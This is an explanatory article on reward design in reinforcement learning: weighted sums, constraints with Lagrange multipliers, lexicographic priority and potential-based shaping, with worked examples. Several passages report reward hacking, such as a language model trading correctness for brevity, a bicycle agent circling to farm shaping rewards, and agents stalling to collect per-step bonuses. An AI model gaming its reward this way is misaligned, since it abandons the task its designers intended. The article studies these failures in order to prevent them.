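# Combining task and auxiliary rewards: fixed weights, constraints and lexicographic priority

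## Task rewards, auxiliary rewards and three ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and to control robots, and they now also use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and using tools such as web search.

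Designers often want to reward more than one thing. For example, a language model should solve a maths problem and preferably keep its answer short. The reward for solving the problem is the task reward, or primary reward. The reward for brevity is an auxiliary reward, which depends on some other feature of the attempt. Combining the two badly can produce a model that gives very short wrong answers. The main options are to add the rewards with a fixed weight, to maximise one while requiring a minimum of the other, or to rank them so that the auxiliary reward only breaks ties. These options differ in how much a badly chosen number, such as the weight or the minimum, can reduce success at the task.

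### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the standard terms. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one), so the trajectory is the whole response, including any tool calls and their results.

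The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, sometimes with later rewards discounted. One policy produces many trajectories, because it chooses its actions partly at random and the environment may be random too. The policy's expected return, J(π), is the average return over these trajectories, and the standard problem is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions did better than usual. The advantage measures this:

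A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many language-model developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), whose baseline takes less compute. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the difference is 0.75 for each correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides these differences by their standard deviation.

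### Why designers add auxiliary rewards

One reason to add an auxiliary reward is that task rewards can be sparse. An agent that receives a reward only on reaching a distant goal may get nothing in its first thousand attempts, and if every attempt scores zero, none has an advantage over another. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a novelty bonus to the task reward with a fixed coefficient. The simplest measure of novelty uses visit counts. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lists one version in which the bonus is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The bonus for the tenth visit is therefore a tenth of the bonus for the first.

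The other reason is that a task reward can leave out things the designer cares about. An agent may run a web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, and a reward based only on the final answer does not penalise the unnecessary search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained an agent on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical, and attached a tag resembling a web-index reference to the factual half, for which search is useful. When they then put the tag on school maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage the extra searches.

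To remedy this, they added an auxiliary reward. A correct answer earned 1, and each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary subtracted 0.5. Searches on the tagged maths problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose to 92.8%. However, a correct answer with three unnecessary calls totals −0.5, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong answer with no calls. This is a priority inversion, in which the auxiliary reward reverses the order that the task reward gives to two attempts.

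A count of tool calls can also enter the reward without a judge. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a penalty of

−α · max(0, n − B) / B

for n calls against a budget B, which depends on the number of calls in a reference solution. Six calls against a budget of four cost half of α, and a model that stays within the budget pays nothing. Length lends itself to the same treatment. In the design of Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, a response earns the full length reward up to a reference length set for each prompt, and the reward then falls to zero at twice that length.

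An efficiency reward cannot replace the task reward. *ASTRA* (2026) trains tool-using agents and tests each half of its reward alone. When the reward was only the share of sub-tasks solved, the agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. Rewarding only sub-tasks solved per call sharply reduced the number of turns.

A designer usually wants brevity and thrift for their own sake, but wants novelty only as a means of finding the task reward. Caron and colleagues point out that a novelty bonus that persists after the agent knows its environment can pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task, so they favour bonuses that fade to zero.

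### Three formulations

Write T(π) for the expected task reward of a policy and X(π) for its expected auxiliary reward. The fixed-weight formulation is

maximise T(π) + w · X(π)

with w a positive number. Turning several rewards into one number is scalarisation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines the scalarisation function generally, as any function that maps a policy's several values to a single one, and the weighted sum is its most familiar case. The coefficient that the designer writes down is the declared weight. The influence that the auxiliary reward really has on the update is its effective weight, and the two can differ if the algorithm rescales the rewards. Conventions vary as well. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, multiply the task reward by 1 − w and the auxiliary by w, so their weight of 0.25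 corresponds to 1/3 in the formula above, and their 0.75 to 3.

The constrained formulation maximises one reward while the other must reach a threshold c. It comes in two versions:

maximise X(π) subject to T(π) ≥ c

maximise T(π) subject to X(π) ≥ c

Caron and colleagues write the novelty bonus as a constraint that requires a certain amount of exploration, and treat the weighted sum as a relaxed form of the same problem. With a constraint, the designer chooses the threshold c instead of the weight w. Training algorithms commonly enforce the threshold through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy meets it.

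Lexicographic priority takes its name from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

maximise X(π) among the policies that maximise T(π)

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give this definition for any number of ranked rewards. They stress that this problem differs from maximising one reward under a constraint on another, and that the designer need not know in advance what level of the first reward is attainable.

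Strict priority allows no trade at all, however favourable. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, therefore worked with slack, the loss of task reward that the designer tolerates for the sake of the auxiliary. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, give the example of a hybrid car whose controller may use slightly more energy than the minimum if it then switches the engine on and off less often. If T* is the highest attainable task reward and δ the slack, the problem becomes

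maximise X(π) subject to T(π) ≥ T* − δ

This has the form of a constraint on the task, with the threshold measured down from the best attainable result. Miura and colleagues note that a fixed threshold can be so tight that no policy satisfies it, which can happen when the designer guesses wrong about what is attainable. A threshold of T* − δ can always be met, at least by the best policy for the task.

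Designers combine any of these with gating, which gives an attempt its full auxiliary reward only if its task reward reaches a set level. The simplest gate gives no auxiliary reward below that level. Leng and colleagues use a softer gate, which caps a failed response's auxiliary reward at its task reward. A gate applies to single attempts, whereas T and X are averages over all the attempts a policy would make.

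### Five policies

An invented example shows how the choices differ. Suppose an agent answers questions using tools, T is the share of questions it answers correctly, and X is a score between 0 and 1 for making few tool calls. Training could produce any of five policies. The last three columns give the weighted sum of T and X for three weights.

| Policy | Task success T | Auxiliary score X | T + 0.2X | T + X | T + 3X |
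|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 3.30 |
| E | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 2.70 |

B has the highest sum for every positive weight below 1/3, C for weights between 1/3 and 2.5, and D for anything larger. Moving from B to C lowers task success by 0.10 and raises the auxiliary score by 0.30, which increases the sum only if the weight is above 1/3. Moving from C to D lowers task success by 0.50 and raises the auxiliary score by 0.20, which increases the sum only if the weight is above 2.5. A designer could therefore multiply the weight by seven and still get C, but just past 2.5, task success drops from 0.80 to 0.30. E is a reasonable compromise, but it never has the highest sum because it lies below the straight line between B and C.

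When the constraint is on the task reward T, the policy selected depends on the threshold. If T must be at least 0.85, B has the highest auxiliary score. At 0.82 the choice is E, which no weight could select, and at 0.80 it is C. No policy meets a threshold of 0.95. The constraint can instead be on the auxiliary reward X. If X must be at least 0.6, E has the best task success among the policies that qualify. If X must be at least 0.9, only D qualifies, and the agent fails 70% of its questions. A threshold protects the reward it applies to, so readers learn little about whether a "constrained" method protects the task unless they know which reward has the threshold.

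Strict priority selects B, which ties with A on task success at 0.90 but has a higher auxiliary score. With a slack of 0.10, every policy with a task success of at least 0.80 is eligible, and C is selected. With a slack of 0.06, E is selected. The designer still has to choose the slack, but it is measured in units of task success and caps the loss. D, for example, is eligible only if the slack is at least 0.60. A weight of 3 gives up more than half of the correct answers, but the designer can't tell this from the weight alone.

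Gating would also rule out D here. D's average auxiliary score is 1.00, the maximum, so every attempt must score 1. If the gate gives no reward for wrong answers, only the 30% of attempts that succeed count, and D's total is 0.30 + 0.30w. C's total would be at least 0.80 + 0.60w, even if all its failures had perfect auxiliary scores, so it is higher than D's at every weight.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

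All of this concerns which policy is optimal under each formula. A training run may arrive at a different policy, so a designer who sees task success fall needs to know whether the formula or the training caused the drop.

The formula for combining rewards can be at fault even when training works well. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with a choice between two behaviours. In the simplest case, one behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward and never the task reward, while the other earns only the task reward, and does so only some of the time because the task is hard. If the two rewards count equally and the task succeeds nine times in ten, the easy behaviour earns 1 on average and the hard one earns 0.9. The optimum is therefore to abandon the task, and a better training algorithm would just reach that optimum more reliably.

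Training can also miss a good optimum. Freitag and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on four manipulation tasks, with auxiliary terms that penalised jerky or effortful movement. When they used the full reward from the start, with the auxiliary terms weighted at 0.25, the arms succeeded 62.1% of the time. When they rewarded only the task until progress levelled off, then phased in the auxiliary terms up to the same weight, success reached 97.6%. The average combined reward was also higher, at 0.349 against 0.282, so training on the full reward from the start had missed a better solution to the same reward. Penalties on movement probably discourage the exploration an arm needs to learn the task.

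Experiments with language models can be harder to diagnose. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics with a bonus for brevity. The model solved 22.0% of the test problems in at least one of four attempts when trained on a plain sum of the two rewards, and 58.1% when trained with a method that credits brevity only on correct answers. In most of their runs with ordinary combination rules, the combined reward kept rising while correctness collapsed. This suggests a bad formula, but a short correct answer earns both rewards, so even under the plain sum a short wrong guess was not the best response wherever the model could have found a short correct answer.

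Part of the difficulty is that a training algorithm has only a handful of attempts and their advantages to work with, not T and X themselves. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, show how a priority inversion arises at the level of advantages. If the algorithm adds the two advantages, with a weight α on the auxiliary one, the total takes the auxiliary's sign whenever the two have opposite signs and the weighted auxiliary advantage is larger in size. For example, a wrong answer with a task advantage of −0.25 and a weighted auxiliary advantage of +0.50 gets a total of +0.25, so the update makes that answer more likely. A smaller α makes such cases rarer but cannot rule them out, because the sizes of the two advantages change from one response to the next.

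## Theory of fixed weights: when the optimum keeps task success

If training always found the policy with the highest weighted sum of task and auxiliary rewards, only the auxiliary weight and the set of possible policies would determine whether that policy was also the best at the task. In many problems, a small enough weight guarantees this, and a short derivation shows how small it must be.

### The safe-weight bound

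Let T* be the highest attainable task reward and π* a policy that attains it, choosing the one with the best auxiliary score if there are several. Let R be the range of the auxiliary score, from the lowest expected value any policy gives to the highest. If π_w is the policy with the highest weighted sum at weight w, then

T(π_w) + w · X(π_w) ≥ T* + w · X(π*)

and therefore

T* − T(π_w) ≤ w · (X(π_w) − X(π*)) ≤ w · R

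The left-hand side is the task reward that the optimum gives up, so this loss is at most wR. Suppose that every policy that is not task-optimal loses at least D. The optimum's loss is then either zero or at least D, so it must be zero if wR is smaller than D. Any positive weight below D/R therefore keeps the optimum task-optimal. Among task-optimal policies, the one with the best auxiliary score has the highest sum, so the result is the same as under lexicographic priority.

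In the five-policy example, A and B succeed 90% of the time and the next best policy, E, succeeds 84% of the time, so the gap D is 0.06. The auxiliary scores run from 0.20 to 1.00, so their range R is 0.8. The bound guarantees that the optimum keeps the 90% success rate for weights below 0.06/0.8 = 0.075, but B stays optimal up to a weight of 1/3.

The bound is conservative because it combines the smallest task loss with the largest auxiliary gain, as if one policy had both. E has the smallest loss, but its auxiliary score is only 0.12 above B's. The exact limit is the lowest ratio of task loss to auxiliary gain, measured from B. The ratio is 0.06/0.12 = 0.50 for E, 0.10/0.30 = 1/3 for C and 0.60/0.50 = 1.20 for D. A designer would need to know the values of all the competing policies to calculate the exact limit.

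Researchers in operations research have studied such weights since at least *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982). Some of their problems can also be solved with much weaker weighting than the worst case requires. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) ranks several objectives and weights each one B times as heavily as the next. In theory B must be "sufficiently large", but B = 2 gave the correct lexicographic solution on the test instances that the solver finished in time.

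### Why the gap is hard to know

To know D, a designer must know the best attainable task reward and the runner-up, and most designers don't know both before training. D can also be zero. A policy that follows B in 99.9% of attempts and C in the rest loses only 0.0001 of task success, and using C less often makes the loss even smaller, so D is zero if it covers all such random mixtures.

The bound still holds because the weighted sum of a mixture is the average of its components' sums, so a mixture can't exceed its best component. It is enough to measure D over deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the underlying geometry for long-run averages in problems with finitely many states and actions. The attainable combinations of objectives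 form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and every weighted sum reaches its optimum at a corner. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same idea to replace a ranked list of objectives with a single weighted sum. The weights are so far apart that lower-ranked objectives can't reverse the comparison between any two corners.

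Large problems have many corners. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million, and two of them may differ only in a state that the agent rarely meets. If the agent meets that state once in 100,000 attempts and a mistake there fails the task, the gap is 0.00001. With R equal to 1, the bound guarantees only weights below 0.00001. A success rate near one half, measured over 10,000 attempts, has a standard error of 0.005, so the effect of an auxiliary reward with such a small weight would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

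The true limit may be far higher, because a policy that sacrifices task success only in a rare state also collects its auxiliary gain only rarely. In question answering, for example, the limit depends on the chance of success and the auxiliary gain from giving up. Suppose an agent can either attempt a question, with probability p of success, or give up at once and gain x in auxiliary score. The weighted sum favours the attempt only if p is greater than wx. With a weight of 0.2 and x equal to 0.5, the best policy gives up on every question that it would solve less than 10% of the time. Under a fixed weight, the agent therefore gives up on the hardest questions first, and average success on a mostly easy test may barely fall.

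Some problems have no gap, even among deterministic policies. For example, a controller with a continuous setting z between 0 and 1 might have T = 1 − z² and X = z. The weighted sum T + wX is highest at z = w/2 for weights up to 2, so every positive weight lowers the task reward, although a weight of 0.2 lowers it by only 0.01.

The bound wR still holds in this case and is the more useful guarantee in practice, because designers can often set R. If the auxiliary score always lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.05 lowers task success at the optimum by at most five percentage points. Here w is the effective weight, not the declared one.

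### What no weight can select

Even a designer who is willing to give up some task success can't reach every compromise by adjusting the weight. In the example, no weight makes E optimal, because E beats B only at weights above 0.50 and beats C only at weights below 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22.

E is nevertheless Pareto-optimal among the five, meaning that no other policy in the table is at least as good on both rewards and better on one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for some choice of weights. On a graph of T against X, these policies lie on the outer edge of the smallest shape without dents containing all the points. Policies B, C and D lie on that edge, and E lies just inside it.

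A random mix of B and C is better than E. If the system follows B in 40% of attempts and C in 60%, its task success is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.84, the same as E's. Its auxiliary score is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, compared with 0.62 for E. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that, in general, no policy can beat the surface formed by mixtures of hull policies on every objective.

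An agent can run a mixture by choosing a policy at random before each attempt and following it to the end. Luo and Pappas show that for neighbouring corners, the agent only needs to randomise in the one state where the two policies differ. The probabilities need adjusting if the policies visit that state at different rates. For an equal mixture of a policy that spends 10% of its time there and one that spends 30%, the agent should take the first policy's action with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25.

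Mixing solves the problem if the designer cares only about averages and can accept random behaviour, but it doesn't help if the system must behave the same way every time. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, for tasks of fixed length, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights if policies may be random, but that this can fail if they must be deterministic.

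Even when randomized policies are allowed, the weight is a poor control. At a weight of exactly 1/3, B, C and all their mixtures have the same sum, about 1.07, and any other weight nearby selects B or C alone. A designer who wants 84% success can't get it by adjusting the weight and has to choose the mixture another way. A learned Lagrange multiplier is also a weight, so the same tie occurs.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* instead recommends Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value of each reward. With a weight of 0.85 on the task shortfall and 0.15 on the auxiliary shortfall, E's largest weighted shortfall is 0.057, compared with 0.075 for B and 0.085 for C, so this formula selects E. However, the designer must know or estimate the best attainable value of each reward. The formula is also no longer a sum of rewards over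 steps, and Luo and Pappas point out that classical dynamic programming depends on such a sum.

### Auxiliary rewards that add up over time

The range R can also grow while the weight stays the same. Many tasks give their reward once, at the end, while the auxiliary reward arrives at every step. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step adds 0.01 of auxiliary reward after weighting. An agent that finishes in 20 steps gets 1.20. An agent that avoids finishing gets 1.00 if the episode limit is 100 steps and 2.00 if the limit is 200. A designer who tests the weight at 100 steps and then doubles the limit might therefore not notice that not finishing has become the better choice.

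Penalties produce the opposite behaviour. If each tool call carries a penalty of 0.01, an agent receives 1 − 1.20 = −0.20 for completing a task that needs 120 calls and 0 for giving up at once. In both cases R grows in proportion to episode length while the reward for success stays the same, so the safe weight shrinks. Rewards with a fixed range avoid this growth. Leng and colleagues' length reward, for example, never falls below zero, however long the response.

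Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate the problem with a robot footballer that receives a reward for goals and an extra one for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Shaping means adding rewards for progress towards a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned a reward on the way towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

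Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a line of positions with a reward of 100 at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent with unlimited time can collect more than any fixed goal reward by going back and forth. A small enough bonus would remove the gain from this loop. Subtracting the bonus, here 3, for every step back also removes the gain, and this works for a bonus of any size.

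### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned that solution into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the return multiplies rewards for each step of delay. With no discounting, γ is 1 and F is simply the change in potential.

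Almost everything cancels when these rewards are added along a trajectory. The discounted total over N steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺ · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Multiplying F by a weight of 10 or 1,000 multiplies the shift but doesn't change the order of the policies. For tasks that never end, the same holds if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero.

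Klassen shows that the expected return from any state s, under any policy, falls by Φ(s). The return for taking a particular action in s falls by the same amount, so the exact advantages don't change. This depends on the potential being zero at the end of the episode. If a time limit stops the episode in a state with a high potential and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the agent is rewarded for being in that state when time runs out.

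The ideal potential is the optimal expected return from each state. It would make the problem easy, but it is what the agent is trying to learn, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In a grid where an attempted move goes the right way about 80% of the time, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of returns. The shaping reward therefore acts as prior knowledge, and can speed up learning if it is accurate or slow it down if it is not.

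Scale can still affect training even when it doesn't change the optimum. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping terms did, but were much less sensitive to scaling.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, apart from rescaling the original reward by a positive factor, any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. A designer can use another kind safely only by knowing more about the environment, such as the bound D/R.

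A penalty on length or tool calls cannot take the potential-based form, because its purpose is to change which policy is best. Suppose the potential is −0.1 times the number of calls so far, with no discounting. Each call then lowers the reward by 0.1. But the potential must be zero at the end, so the last step adds back everything that was subtracted, and the total is the same whether the agent made two calls or thirty. Without this final addition the penalty works, but it is no longer potential-based and the guarantee no longer applies. The potential-based version can't break ties either, so A and B in the example would remain equally good.

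### Reducing the weight to zero

Novelty bonuses usually don't fit the potential-based form either, since they depend on how often the agent has visited a state and not just on the state. A common alternative is to reduce their weight during training. Once the weight reaches zero, only the task reward is left to maximise, and D and R no longer matter.

Some bonuses fade without a schedule. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, shrink to zero as the agent learns. Bonuses for prediction error may not fade if part of the environment is random, because the agent's predictions there keep failing and it keeps receiving the bonus even after it has learned all it can about that part.

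Reducing the auxiliary weight to zero restores the right optimum, but the policy may no longer be able to reach it. Suppose a language model has drifted into giving short wrong answers and now solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With groups of eight responses, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so the other 99.2% of groups contain no task reward to learn from. The schedule also adds parameters to choose, and their timing matters because the agent may not yet have found the task reward if the weight falls too early, or may have settled into poor behavior if it falls too late.

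Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, also point out that when an algorithm estimates the return of each action, past bonuses remain part of the estimates. Changing the weight affects only future rewards, so the agent may go on exploring too much or move back and forth between neighbouring states. Morere and Ramos propose learning separate estimates for the task and exploration, then adding them with a weight only when the agent chooses an action. Setting that weight to zero stops the deliberate exploration immediately.

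Decay does not suit a lasting preference such as brevity, because at a weight of zero the reward no longer favours B over A. The model may stay concise from earlier training, but further training can undo this without lowering the reward. For such preferences, raising the weight during training, as Freitag and colleagues did for their robot arms, makes more sense. The optimum at the end of training still depends on the final weight, so that weight has to be small enough to preserve task success.

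## Theory of constraints: multipliers, thresholds and what is constrained

With a fixed weight, the designer learns only after training how much task success and auxiliary score it produces. With a constraint, the designer chooses the level that one of the two rewards must reach, and the training algorithm searches for a weight that achieves it. The theory behind this is sound, but even the correct weight may not determine the correct policy, which causes much of the instability in practice. How well a constraint protects the task depends mostly on which reward it applies to.

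### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Reinforcement-learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained MDP adds further rewards, each with a threshold that its expected total must reach. With one auxiliary reward, the problem is

maximise T(π) subject to X(π) ≥ c

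Many papers write the constraint as a cost that must stay below a limit, which is the same with the signs reversed. The usual approach is to work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = T(π) + λ · (X(π) − c)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λc is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L is the one that maximises T + λX. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can find it, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out.

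Each round of training has three steps. The algorithm updates the policy using T + λX as the reward, then runs the policy and measures its average auxiliary score x, and finally changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − x))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises if the score is below the threshold and falls if the score is above it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic rule with GRPO.

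Suppose the auxiliary score in the five-policy example must be at least 0.65. The multiplier starts at 0, η is 1, and each update finds the best policy for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Task success | Auxiliary score | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | B | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | B | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
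| 4 | 0.45 | C | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | B | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 6 | 0.45 | C | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.15 |

From the third round on, training alternates between B and C. Over these rounds, task success averages 0.85 and the auxiliary score averages 0.65. This is the best possible result under the constraint. A system can achieve it by following B in half its attempts and C in the other half, but no single round produces that policy.

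### Strong duality

For each multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A policy that meets the constraint has X − c of at least zero, so its L is at least as large as its task reward. Therefore, d(λ) is an upper bound on the best task reward attainable under the constraint. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum.

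In the example, d is 0.90 at a multiplier of 0, 0.87 at 0.2, 0.85 at 1/3 and 0.95 at 1. The lowest value is 0.85, which equals the task success of the half-and-half mixture, so the gap is zero. If the system had to use one of the five policies every time, the best choice would be C, with a task success of 0.80, and the gap would be 0.05.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero in general if the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. This isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Their proof works instead with the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action:

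ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward is linear in ρ, since it is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The attainable occupancy measures form a convex set, so the average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, recovers that policy by choosing action a in each state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total ρ of all actions in that state. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that such programs and their duals have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

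A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate every policy to within an error ε, the resulting loss is bounded by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. They add that many networks for continuous control don't meet this condition because they output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't steer left half the time and right half the time, and would centre its actions on going straight ahead.

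The result also assumes a single known or learnable environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which a transition probability can take any value between two bounds and the policy must meet the constraint in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this case and disappears when the bounds are equal.

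### Why the right weight is not enough

Even when the gap is zero, replacing a constraint with the correct fixed weight may not give the same policy. Paternain and colleagues show that weights and thresholds trace out the same Pareto front, but the correct multiplier in the example is 1/3, the weight at which B, C and all their mixtures tie. Training with that fixed weight could produce B, which misses the required auxiliary score by 0.15, or C, which gives up five percentage points more task success than the constraint requires.

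*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place, R₀. From R₀ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

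In the weighted sum, each region has its own weight and R₀ has a weight of 1. If both regions have weights below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one region has the highest weight of the three, the best policy never leaves it. If all the weights are 1, every policy collects the same reward, so the sum can't be used to choose between them.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good as any other strategy. But Bob could then switch to paper and beat her. Alice's solution is the one strategy against which Bob gains nothing by changing his. Similarly, the policy that solves a constrained problem is the one against which changing the multiplier gains nothing.

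Such ties are probably common. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. A constrained problem often needs a random one, and in that case the best multiplier must leave at least two policies tied. The amount of randomness can be small. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that for long-run averages in a class of finite problems, K constraints never require random choices in more than K states.

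For other constraints, a weight is enough. If the designer in the five-policy example requires an auxiliary score of exactly 0.80, C is the solution, and any weight between 1/3 and 2.5 selects it.

### Oscillation and its remedies

The tie explains why training with multipliers tends to oscillate, even when the policy changes gradually. Let p be the share of attempts that follow C instead of B. Moving from B to C changes the weighted sum by 0.3λ − 0.1, so suppose that training changes p at this rate. The auxiliary score is 0.5 + 0.3p, which falls short of 0.65 by 0.3 · (0.5 − p), and the multiplier grows at a rate of η times the shortfall. Combining the two gives

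p″ = 0.3 · λ′ = 0.09η · (0.5 − p)

This is the equation of a spring without friction. Unless it starts exactly at rest, p keeps swinging around 0.5.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, derive the general form of this equation. Friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, and there is none here because both rewards are linear in p. In their terms, the usual multiplier rule is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. They add a proportional term that responds to the current error and a derivative term that responds to a worsening one, as engineers do in thermostats and cruise control:

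λ = max(0, K_I · accumulated shortfall + K_P · current shortfall + K_D · recent worsening)

In the example, the proportional term adds −0.09K_P · p′ to the spring equation. This acts as friction, so the swings die out and p settles at 0.5.

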